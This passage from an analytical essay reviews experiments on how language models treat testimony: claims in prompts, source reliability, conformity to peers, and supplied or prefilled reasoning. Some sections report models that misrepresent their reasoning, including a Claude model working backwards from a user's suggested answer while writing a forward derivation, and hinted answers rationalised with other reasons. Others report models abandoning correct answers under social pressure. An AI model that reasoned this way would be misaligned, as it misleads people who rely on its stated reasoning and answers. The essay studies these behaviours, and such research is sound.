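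In the first test, the experimenter alters a premise so that the conclusion no longer follows. In the weather example, "it will neither snow nor rain" becomes "it will snow but not rain". The other premise covers only what happens if it doesn't snow, so nothing now follows about the sun, but the speaker still says "therefore, it will be sunny". If the model repeats the speaker's conclusion in 92 of 100 altered problems, it has mostly been accepting conclusions. A model that made the inferences would object, just as Siegel's pizza eater would change his mind if the grease turned out to be glare. The experimenter should mix in unaltered problems so that a model can't do well by objecting every time.

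The second test uses 100 new problems that need the same step and are equally hard, so the model would again solve about 10 alone. The inferences stated earlier stay in the prompt, but nobody states the new conclusions. The model solves 11. In a separate run, the speaker explains the step instead of only stating inferences, and the model solves 60.

| Condition (invented numbers) | Solved out of 100 | Gain over working alone |
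|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 | |
| Told the conclusions, same problems | 95 | 85 |
| Told the earlier conclusions, new problems | 11 | 1 |
| Given an explanation, new problems | 60 | 50 |

A gain of one problem could easily be luck. With 100 problems in each group, the standard error of the difference between 10% and 11% is

√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.11 × 0.89/100) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with no gain at all, though also with a true gain of up to 9 points or so. The difference between 11 and 60 is more than eight times its standard error. This is the pattern Hlobil would expect, since an explanation can give a listener an inference and a bare statement can't. If the model had solved 60 of the new problems after being told only the earlier conclusions, the functional thesis would be in trouble, unless the examples had helped it to work out the step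 for itself. People often learn from examples in that way.

Reliability matters to a listener who depends on the speaker. Suppose the experimenter says the speaker was wrong in nine of the last ten cases, and the score with stated conclusions drops from 95 to 20 on the original problems, while the score with an explanation drops only from 60 to 57 on the new ones. The first score depended on trust, and the second depended mostly on the explanation's content. But a score that stays at 95 whoever is speaking wouldn't show that the model infers, because it might be copying the conclusion regardless of the source. This test therefore needs the other two.

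In the last test, the speaker says that the premises are right but that she was wrong to draw the conclusions from them. It matters that she retracts only the inference, because even a perfect reasoner would give up the conclusions if she retracted the premises. The score with stated conclusions drops to 13, and the score with an explanation stays at 56. The retracted words remain in the prompt, where self-attention can still draw on them, so a model may go on using them even after it acknowledges the retraction.

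The last two tests also catch a case that the second one misses. A speaker could state the step as a general rule, covering snow, rain, shops and everything else, without explaining why it works. A model that trusts her could use the rule as a premise in each new problem, also solve 60, and appear to have learned to make the inference. If its score fell back to about 10 when she retracted the rule, it had been relying on her word for it.

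Retraction is harder after training because a developer can't delete one sentence from the weights, and training on a correction only changes them again. The developer can instead train two copies of the same model, one on the stated inferences alone and the other on those inferences plus a notice that their author made them up. If both copies solve the new problems equally well, training taught them the step regardless of whether anyone should have believed the author.

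## Experiments in which a model is told a claim in its prompt

A model that reads only "the bridge is closed" gets no reasons for the claim, so it can accept the claim or weigh it against what it learned about the bridge in training. A careful listener would also consider who is speaking, and would trust a colleague with a good record more than a stranger who stands to gain from being believed. Researchers usually test whether models do this by asking a question, then asking it again with somebody's claim added to the prompt.

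### Claims with and without a speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested how models respond to a claim that has no speaker. They gave six small open-weight models multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. After each answer, they added six lines asserting the same wrong option and asked the question again. Some versions attributed the lines to speakers, while one only repeated "The answer is B". They then counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

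| Added before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same, from named peers who sound fairly sure | 66.8% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| An option that doesn't exist, no speaker | 15.2% |

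These models accept claims very readily, and the speaker makes only a modest difference. They abandoned 67.7% of their correct answers even when the wrong one appeared in a corrupted log, which hardly anyone would vouch for. This suggests that they don't accept lines without a speaker only because they think the user who wrote the prompt is vouching for them. The models also corrected 63.1% of their mistakes when the right answer was repeated without a speaker.

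The models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than current leading systems. Greater size alone may not help, though, because in the one model family that Hu and Qu tested at several sizes, the larger models gave way more often.

### How much a source's reliability counts

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used real news sites and questions with numerical answers. Suppose the true number of pupils per teacher in some country is 30 and a model's first answer, P₁, is 40. The researchers tell it that a certain site says 60, and it changes its answer to 50, which is P₂. With T for the truth and C for the site's claim, they calculate

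size of the update: Δ = |P₁ − P₂| = 10

improvement on offer: I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T| = 10 − 30 = −20

A negative *I* means that the claim is further from the truth than the model's own first answer. A good listener should update more when *I* is higher and when the site is more reliable. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured both tendencies with rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, using 132 sites whose reliability other researchers had scored.

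The correlation between update size and reliability was between 0.019 and 0.06 for every model. Given the same question and the same claim, a model updated more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52% of the time. The correlation between update size and improvement varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5, the newest model in the set. Larger and newer models were better at resisting bad claims but no better at distinguishing good sources from bad ones.

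When the researchers had the models rate each site before updating, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores, so they were informative but imperfect. With this prompt, the size of a model's updates had a correlation of 0.46 with its own ratings, so the models made only partial use of them.

Some of this may not be a failure, because a news site's general reliability may be weak evidence that it has the right figure for teachers in Angola in 1984. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that credibility can depend on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences between sources also depend on the subject. The researchers gave twelve models items with the same content but different source labels and asked which item was better. The models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal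 of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

For each of 3,855 events, Khan and colleagues also had models choose among three real news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and telling a model not to favour any source did little to prevent this. Some preferences depended on the form of the name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its ordinary name but only 53% under its X handle.

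Source labels therefore strongly affect what a model chooses to read or recommend, but have very little effect on how far it revises a number. The tasks differ in other ways, but the results fit the gap that Ashkinaze and colleagues found between rating a source and acting on the rating.

### A speaker's track record

A model's training text may contain thousands of opinions about a famous newspaper, which could affect whether the model believes it. To avoid this problem, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) uses two invented speakers, Oren and Teo, who live in a fictional village called Harrow and predict each week what the river will do. The prompt contains a log of twenty weeks of predictions and outcomes, in which one man is right 18 times and the other 10 times. Local reductionists require this sort of evidence about a particular speaker before you may believe him. Guan switched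 the names between prompts so that a preference for one name couldn't explain the results.

One of the men then makes a new claim, and the model rates how likely it is to be true from 0 to 100. If C is the rating, the effect of the record is

D = C(claim from the better forecaster) − C(same claim from the worse one)

For new river forecasts, D ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points across six models. A careful listener who started at 50% and expected each man to be right as often as he was in the log would rate the better forecaster's claim at 90 and the other's at 50, so her D would be 40. It would be slightly lower if she allowed for luck over only twenty weeks. Qwen and Claude Sonnet came close to her D, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record less than half as much weight.

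Guan also asked the models how many times each man had been right and which of them they would consult. The models chose the better forecaster in 96 to 100% of trials. Haiku, Sonnet and Qwen gave him an average of exactly 18 correct weeks, which is the right count, but GPT-5's average was 14.25. You can tell which of two people is better without counting exactly, so the choices broadly agree with the counts even where the counts are wrong. But you can't tell from either how much a model will trust the better forecaster, since the three models with the right count had values of D between 29.8 and 41.1.

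The experiment was mainly meant to test how far this trust extends. Guan wrote eight pairs of explanations for events in the village, one natural and one spiritual. For example, a summer fever starts in the goat pens, or the spirits of the burial ground send it. Nobody in the story can check either explanation. The models initially rated the spiritual explanations very low, between 0 and 7, which left little room for a forecaster to lose credibility. So Guan also ran a version in which the model answers as a lifelong resident of a village where everyone accepts that spirits exist. In that version, the spiritual explanations started between 26 and 63.

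| Value of D | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, as resident | Spiritual causes, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
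| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The river record raised five models' confidence in natural explanations but hardly changed their confidence in spiritual ones. Four of the five still showed this difference when their starting confidence in spiritual explanations left room for change. The difference disappeared for Qwen, so its low starting confidence probably explains its original result. For Llama, the record affected further forecasts but had almost no effect on anything else, including other facts about the same river.

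A sentence about how the better forecaster makes his predictions also changed how far the models trusted him. In some prompts he says that he reads a marked post in the water, and in others that a river spirit shows him what will happen. His record is the same in both, but D for natural causes was about 5 to 18 points lower in every model when he credited the spirit. For Haiku and Qwen, saying that he had an intuitive sense of the river lowered D at least as much, so those two may give less weight to any method that nobody can check. Crediting the spirit generally didn't raise D for spiritual causes either. The clear exception was Sonnet as a resident, where D for spiritual causes was 20.8 when he credited the spirit and 2.0 when he credited the post. Sonnet's trust in him seems to have depended on what his record was evidence for. That result rests on eight pairs of claims and one response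 to each prompt, so it needs repeating.

Guan's other two studies compare models with people. In one, a scientist or a spiritual leader says something impressive-sounding but meaningless, such as "It is in refining that we are guided". People on average rated the scientist's version 4.34 out of 7 for credibility and the spiritual leader's 3.69. Each of the six models answered both as itself and in the role of the human participants, and in ten of these twelve combinations the model found the spiritual leader more credible. When Guan rewrote the nonsense in the vocabulary of physics, the models found the scientist more credible in ten of the twelve. There were only two statements of each kind, so it's unclear how general the reversal is.

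The remaining study asked people how confident they would be in one of their own beliefs if an expert they trusted said that how it works is "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 0.61 points out of 7 for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models played the same people, confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but barely changed for religious ones.

The models seem to sort speakers by subject more sharply than people do. Guan raises the possibility that they picked up this habit from text in which spiritual leaders use spiritual words and scientists use technical ones. The river forecasts are harder to explain this way, because the training text contains no information about whether Oren or Teo is reliable, so the models had to learn that from the log.

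### Speakers with something to gain

A speaker may know the truth and have a reason to hide it. People often allow for this. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), they find scientific research less credible once they learn that it had private funding. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a formal account of how a listener should reason about motives. In this account, a speaker's payoff from getting you to act is

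R = λ·R_L + (1 − λ)·R_S

where R_L is what you, the listener, gain, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. Say that buying a bad flat would be worth −4 to you and that the estate agent's commission is worth 10 to her. If λ is 0.5, her payoff from recommending the flat is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 10 = 3, so she would recommend it although it is bad, and her recommendation tells you little. Without the commission her payoff would be −2, so you could take a recommendation from her as a good sign.

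Wu and colleagues gave models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to earn. The correlation with people's judgements was above 0.9 for models that answer without extended reasoning, and 0.64 to 0.87 for reasoning models. When the researchers used 300 real advertisements from YouTube videos instead, the models' correlation with the formal account fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised it substantially. As with the news sites, the models could use information about a speaker when the prompt set it out, but often failed to use it unprompted.

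In another experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image, then received another player's answer. Like people, the models changed their estimates slightly more when they had "spied" on the answer than when the other player had offered it as advice. Only the advice was testimony, because the other player didn't tell the models the answer they spied on.

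### Other models' answers

In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants went along with the rest of their group about 32% of the time when everyone else gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses this figure as a baseline for models facing seven unanimous peers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, chose between two words for a sentence. When a model often gave both words unprompted, one other participant's choice shifted its answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants shifted them by 49. The shift was zero when the others chose a far-fetched word.

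So these models don't simply copy whatever the group says. But a model can switch between two words it already treated as acceptable without changing any belief. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that, on questions with a right answer, models that give up their own answer mostly move to the group's rather than spreading across the other options, so the group does more than make them unsure.

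Social psychologists distinguish treating other people's answers as evidence from going along with them because of social pressure, as *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) explains. Treating the answers as evidence changes what a person believes, while yielding to pressure may change only what the person says. Models also show signs of yielding to pressure. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), adding evaluation to the scenario increased conformity in five of six models, although the evaluation gave them no new evidence about the question.

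You can test whether a person's belief has changed by asking them again in private. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) tried something similar with models that had conformed, asking what they thought of the others' answers and what they would choose if asked again. In about half of 254 cases, Llama3-70B admitted that the others had influenced it and changed its answer. Qwen2-72B mostly denied any influence and kept its answer. The question itself refers to the others' answers, which may hint that the model should reconsider, so this isn't quite a private interview.

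*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) first gives agents a private opinion, then lets them watch a group discussion. Most agents privately disagreed with the apparent consensus but hid their disagreement, and this continued in all eight models without the instruction to fit in. However, the private opinion was part of the prompt, so it is unsurprising that it persisted.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) measures how strongly an agent's internal states represent its original premise after it gives in to its peers, and divides this by the strength when its peers agree with it. The ratio was 1.35 for a small Qwen model that rarely gave in and 0.06 for a Llama model that gave in 90% of the time. The low ratio does not establish that Llama had really changed its mind, because another setting of the measure raised it to 0.34, and mentioning a different premise also weakened the signal even when the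 answer stayed the same. *Silent Dissent* therefore treats the ratios as an observation, not a finding.

If the other group members' answers are deleted and the original question is asked in a new conversation, the model will answer as it did at first, apart from random variation, because its weights haven't changed. This would happen however sincerely it had agreed with the group, so the private interview can't separate belief from compliance here. A better test would delete the other members' answers but keep the model's revised answer in the prompt.

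A model that revises its answer after being told a claim might stick to the new answer just because it appears to be its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model was more reluctant to accept opposing advice when it could see its earlier answer. It changed its answer more often when the researchers had replaced that earlier answer with a wrong one, so it wasn't merely copying what it saw. A test of whether a model has accepted a claim should therefore include new questions that depend on the claim, such as which route to take if the claim is that a bridge is closed.

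### Whether asserting something expresses belief

When your colleague says that the bridge is closed, you normally assume that she believes it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed how odd it would be if she said "the bridge is closed, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation of Moore's paradox is that asserting something presents you as believing it, so the second half takes back what the first implied. A listener who missed this would be missing part of what makes a sentence testimony.

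Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on sentences in which a speaker states an everyday fact and then denies believing it. The sentences covered 200 such facts. A character called Robin says, for instance, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and the model decides whether this makes sense. Nearly all the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more often, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

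The researchers then changed the scenario so that a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which is sensible because she is no longer vouching for the sentence. The new setting raised the models' acceptance of this combination by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off, but raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points. Most models can therefore distinguish between asserting a sentence and only reading it aloud.

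Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the models reach these verdicts by thinking about the speaker. They asked each model what Robin might say in twelve situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said the odd sentence. In one situation, engineers' evidence shows that a glass skywalk is safe, but Robin can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what she might say, most models had her say that it isn't safe, which follows the rule that you should assert only what you believe. But when asked where she might say "it is safe, but I don't believe that", many of the same models thought she might well say it in this situation.

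With reasoning switched on, the listeners allowed the paradoxical sentence in 27 to 58% of the situations where the same models wouldn't have had Robin say it, depending on the model family. Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

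This conclusion may be a little strong. People who hear an odd remark look for a situation that would explain it, even one in which they wouldn't have made the remark themselves, so some mismatch between speaking and listening is reasonable. But it is a fair warning that a model can give the right verdict on an assertion without working out what the speaker believes. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model is more likely to believe that the gate is closed when Robin asserts it than when she reads it from a worksheet.

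### When trust and belief support each other

In Harrow, the log shows who has been right. Often you have no such log, and judge a source partly by whether its claims seem true, while judging the claims partly by how far you trust the source. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, model what can go wrong. Suppose you are 60% sure that the local paper is trustworthy. If it is, its reports about the bridge have a probability of 0.8, and if it isn't, 0.2. Your belief in the reports is then

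P(report) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

When the paper reports on the bridge again, you treat the report as evidence about the paper, using Bayes's rule:

P(trustworthy | report) = (0.8 × 0.6) / 0.56 ≈ 0.86

You now trust the paper more, so you also find its reports more believable, and the cycle continues.

| | Trust in the paper | Belief in its reports |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.56 |
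| After one further report | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| After two | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| After three | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Asher and Hunter print 0.74 where the table has 0.71, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. Trust approaches 1, and belief approaches 0.8, the appropriate level for a trustworthy paper's reports. If you also assume that whatever the paper leaves out is probably false, then as your trust in the paper grows, your belief in a rival report falls, from 0.44 to 0.21 in this example. You may end up unable to learn from anyone else. Asher and Hunter argue that rules for checking sources don't reliably prevent this, because a skilled source can always produce an argument against its critics.

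Nobody has checked the bridge in this example, and the later reports could repeat the first one word for word. The result depends on the reader counting them as new evidence, which a sensible reader would not do. Language models may be prone to this mistake. Hu and Qu found that repeating one wrong answer could persuade a model more than having several different speakers each give it once. Their finding shows that repetition can increase belief in a claim, but not that it can increase trust in a source, so it supports only half of the cycle.

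An independent check can break the cycle. With the same probabilities, each new report multiplies the odds that the paper is trustworthy by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three reports raise the odds from 1.5 to 96. If you then went to the river and found an error in the paper, and such errors were four times as likely from an untrustworthy paper, the odds would fall to 24. Two more errors would return them to 1.5. The models in Guan's experiment can use the log for this kind of check.

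### Claims that last only as long as the prompt

None of these experiments changes a model's weights, so the model's acceptance of a claim may last only as long as the prompt, and the model has to infer from the log that Oren is reliable each time it answers. This doesn't rule out quasi-belief in Chalmers's sense. But if a belief has to belong to the model itself, these experiments can't show that the model has acquired one, however well it judges the speaker's reliability.

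Also, in most of the experiments the model gives a single answer or rating, which is weak evidence even of a belief that lasts for one conversation. Guan didn't test how the ratings relate to what a model would say or recommend in open conversation. For example, a model might rate the goat pens as a likely source of the fever and later in the same conversation advise a family to move in next to them.

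## Experiments in which a model is given someone else's reasoning in its prompt

If a colleague shows you half of a calculation, you can continue it as well as believe or doubt it. Researchers can easily set this up for a language model. With many open-weight models, they can write the start of the model's chain of thought themselves, a technique known as prefilling, and the model then continues the text as if it had written the beginning. They can also put somebody's conclusion in the user's message and see what reasoning the model writes to go with it.

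A model given someone else's reasoning may accept the conclusion, use the link between premises and conclusion as a premise, or make the inference itself. Most of the researchers wanted to know whether a chain of thought is a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, or whether several models could share one piece of reasoning. They weren't trying to distinguish the three outcomes, but their results often favour one over the others.

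### Shortened, corrupted and suggested reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut some of the models' chains of thought short and put mistakes into others to see whether the final answers changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the models could still reach correct answers after such changes. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes 2023 work by Gao in which GPT models solved arithmetic word problems correctly even after Gao had shifted a number in an intermediate step by up to 3.

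Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in four boxes of six plus five loose ones, and the experimenter changes the line "4 × 6 = 24" in the supplied reasoning to "4 × 6 = 26". A model that uses the line as a premise will answer 31. If the model answers 29, it has either corrected the mistake or worked from the original question, so it did not take the altered step on trust. But the models could solve most of the problems in these experiments anyway, and Hlobil's thesis is about inferences that the listener can't make alone.

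Also in 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in the prompt that favoured a particular answer. The models often chose that answer and gave other reasons for it in their chain of thought. Although the chain of thought presents the answer as following from those reasons, the model may have settled on the answer before writing them.

Two 2026 studies of models' internals support this order of events. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes trained on its activations could predict that it would rationalise the hinted answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, argue more generally that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they begin the chain of thought. If so, a fluent derivation is poor evidence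 that the model made the inference it wrote down.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests overstate how unfaithful chains of thought are. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions a comparison in which three reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought, were substantially more faithful than models without that training. The comparison covered only one dataset and one kind of hint.

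*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a hint isn't a step in a derivation. A model converting the hexadecimal number 66666 may work digit by digit and need to write down the result, 419,430, so that it can refer back to it later. But a hint can influence the model even if it never writes "the user hinted at B". Similarly, a person who believes a colleague may defend the belief with her own reasons and forget to mention the colleague. So a model's failure to acknowledge the hint doesn't show that the rest of its reasoning had no effect on its answer. Better evidence that the model accepted the hinted conclusion is that its answer changes to match when the experimenter moves the hint to another option.

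### Working backwards from a suggested answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, got from a user's conclusion to the steps that supposedly support it. The task was to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The user said that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

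The model can't calculate that cosine, at least not directly. It nevertheless wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. The true value, if 23423 is in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 isn't far off, but the model didn't get it from the cosine. It got it from the user's answer and the multiplication it was about to do:

4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

To find this out, Lindsey and colleagues needed a way to describe what the model was computing. A single neuron in a language model usually has several unrelated functions, so you learn little from knowing that it is active. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the part of the model that contains these neurons. The replacement has 30 million features, which are units that are rarely active and often represent something a person can name, such as Texas or the digit 5.

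For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much every active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings to produce a diagram of intermediate steps called an attribution graph. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, so the graph also includes nodes for the difference, and nobody can interpret those.

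A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the original's activations. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas probably wouldn't do this.

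They tested the cosine case in the same way. Suppressing the features for the user's 4, for the 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new suggestion. When the task needed √0.64 instead, which the model can calculate, it still reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

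In the cosine case, the model accepted the user's conclusion, 4, and inferred from it that the cosine was 0.8, since the answer is five times the cosine. This is an ordinary inference from a premise taken on trust, which Hlobil allows. But the model wrote the reverse inference, from 0.8 to 4, so a reader of the chain of thought would credit it with a calculation it never did.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. The graphs treat the model's attention as fixed, so they can't explain why the model attended to the user's answer. Some of the suppression tests are less independent than they look because the intervention itself guarantees certain internal effects, so the researchers put most weight on changes in the model's output. They call the cosine example somewhat artificial,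 and they knew roughly what they were looking for. The example shows that a model can reason backwards from someone's answer, but not how often models do.

### Reasoning about the wrong problem

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave reasoning steps, rather than a hint containing only a conclusion, to 15 open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether models could collaborate by taking turns on one chain of thought, which requires each model to drop bad steps and build on good ones.

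They tested the first ability on 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight of its attempts. They cut off a model's own reasoning about one problem at some point, then added the words "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of its reasoning about a different problem. The model then had to continue. If it carried on with the inserted reasoning, it would answer the wrong problem.

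The models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, compared with the 100% they had managed alone. The average was 59.1% on programming problems. Skill at mathematics didn't ensure recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark scores of the 15 models but recovered in only a third of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B, one of the weaker models, nearly always recovered.

| Where the inserted reasoning begins | Average of 15 models | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Qwen-32B | AM-Thinking-32B |
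|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 56% | 97% | 21% | 16.5% |
| After 20% of the model's own reasoning | 77% | 99.5% | 70.5% | 29% |
| After 40% | 80% | 99% | 78.5% | 36.5% |
| After 60% | 81% | 98.5% | 90.5% | 41% |
| After 80% | 81% | 98% | 88.5% | 44% |

Li and Goyal suggest that the beginning matters so much because models usually open by restating the question, which keeps later reasoning on track. When they left the model's own first paragraph in place before the insertion, the average recovery rate at the start rose from 56% to 84.5%. That paragraph added no information, since the question was already in the prompt.

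In the original test, the inserted steps came from the model being tested. Li and Goyal repeated the test with steps from five other models and got similar results. AM-Thinking-32B recovered 33.4% of the time from its own misplaced reasoning and 33.9% of the time from other models'. The largest change for any model was about 8 percentage points.

A model that fails this test doesn't fit any of the three outcomes. The inserted text makes no claim about the original problem, so the model can't have accepted a conclusion about it or learned a link that bears on it. The insertion led the model to continue the wrong text. The result is useful mainly as a warning that, in the other experiments too, a model that carries on smoothly from someone's steps may be continuing the text without taking those steps to support an answer.

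In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also inserted incorrect steps about the right problem. In one example, the problem describes a polynomial p of degree 5 with p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for every whole number n from 2 to 7, and asks for p(8). The answer is 3/56. The inserted reasoning works through the problem but contains a mistake, and it ends with a confident statement that p(8) = 1/9. A model that then answers 1/9 has accepted that conclusion, since valid reasoning from the problem wouldn't produce it.

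The models were much less accurate after incorrect reasoning was inserted than when they solved the problems from scratch. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of that reasoning helped a good deal, but accuracy was still far below the from-scratch level. So the models could make the right inference but often failed to because they had been given a wrong one. Hlobil asks whether testimony can add an inference for human listeners, whereas here it seems to have interfered with one.

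Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise unhelpful reasoning when asked about it directly. Most could recognise reasoning about an irrelevant question, and the larger models were better at it. But when the researchers inserted the same kind of reasoning into the chain of thought, the models tended to continue it. Short insertions were often more likely to mislead larger models than smaller ones.

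A model that judges some steps irrelevant and then reasons from them resembles Hlobil's irrational reasoner, who draws a conclusion from premises she believes are irrelevant to it. However, the judgement and the reasoning happened in separate prompts, so no single instance of the model did both. It would be stronger evidence if a model wrote "this is about a different question" and then continued the irrelevant steps anyway.

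### Correct steps from a stronger model

Li and Goyal's other test comes closer to Hlobil's thesis because it uses problems that a model can't reliably solve alone. For each of ten models, they chose mathematics problems that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They put the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a successful solution by a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) at the start of the weaker model's chain of thought and let the weaker model finish.

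On the problems too hard for all ten models, no model solved more than 9.2% on average. Even when given 80% of the solution, the best model solved only 14.2%. Scores were higher, between 19.7% and 35%, when each model was tested on its own set of hard problems. But a nearly finished solution may already contain the answer, so Li and Goyal also counted how often it did.

| Share of the solution shown | R1-Qwen-1.5B: solved | Answer already shown | R1-Qwen-32B: solved | Answer already shown |
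|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.6% | 7.7% | 14.2% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 23.1% | 17.2% | 19.7% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 24.9% | 12.4% |
| 80% | 43.0% | 46.2% | 31.2% | 22.6% |

In the last row, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved fewer problems than it had been given answers to. Li and Goyal found that models often failed to recognise a correct answer in the supplied steps, rejected it and followed a wrong approach. A trusting listener wouldn't do this, so these models weren't always accepting conclusions either.

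It also makes the results harder to interpret. Averaged over the ten models, they solved 26.7% of the problems, and the supplied steps contained the answer in 18.6% of cases. If a model gives the right answer in a share r of the cases that contain it, then the share it solves of the remaining cases is

(0.267 − 0.186 × r) / (1 − 0.186)

This is 10% if the models always used an answer they had been given (r = 1), and 21% if they used it half the time (r = 0.5). A model that solves one problem in eight without help would get 12.5%. So the supplied steps may have enabled some new solutions, but these figures are also consistent with almost none.

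Li and Goyal tested whether the weaker models were only thrown off by another model's way of writing. They gave them partial solutions to problems the models could already solve every time, and the models still solved more than 98% of them, so unfamiliar text wasn't the obstacle. The models could continue from someone else's steps when they could have taken such steps themselves, but mostly couldn't when they needed the help.

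This is roughly what Hlobil's thesis predicts if the steps are bare assertions. The model can accept each line of the partial solution, but that doesn't enable it to make the remaining inferences. The result is a little surprising if the partial solution counts as an explanation, because Hlobil says that explanations can enable a listener to infer. But a chain of thought isn't a very good explanation, because the stronger model wrote it to reach an answer, without a reader in mind, and may have left out steps it didn't need to write out. A better comparison would have the stronger model explain the difficult step to the weaker one, as a teacher would.

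The programming results give more support to the view that supplied steps can help. The seven models in this test solved between 36% and 56% of the problems that were hard for them. Li and Goyal then made the models answer immediately after the supplied steps, without further reasoning. With 80% of the solution shown, R1-Qwen-1.5B got 66% right under this condition and 60.8% when it could continue reasoning. The model could evidently find the answer in the supplied steps, and its own reasoning slightly reduced its accuracy, so its success is a case of accepting the supplied conclusion.

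OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved differently when it was given only the first 20% of a solution. It solved 10.4% of the problems when it had to answer at once and 29.4% when it could continue reasoning. The extra 19 percentage points had to come from the model's own reasoning, and the gain is probably too large to come from trying again on problems it rarely solves. In those cases, the supplied steps may have led the model to the right approach, and it then made the remaining inferences itself. Hlobil would say that the steps helped the model to realise something for itself, which is his third condition for excluding a case.

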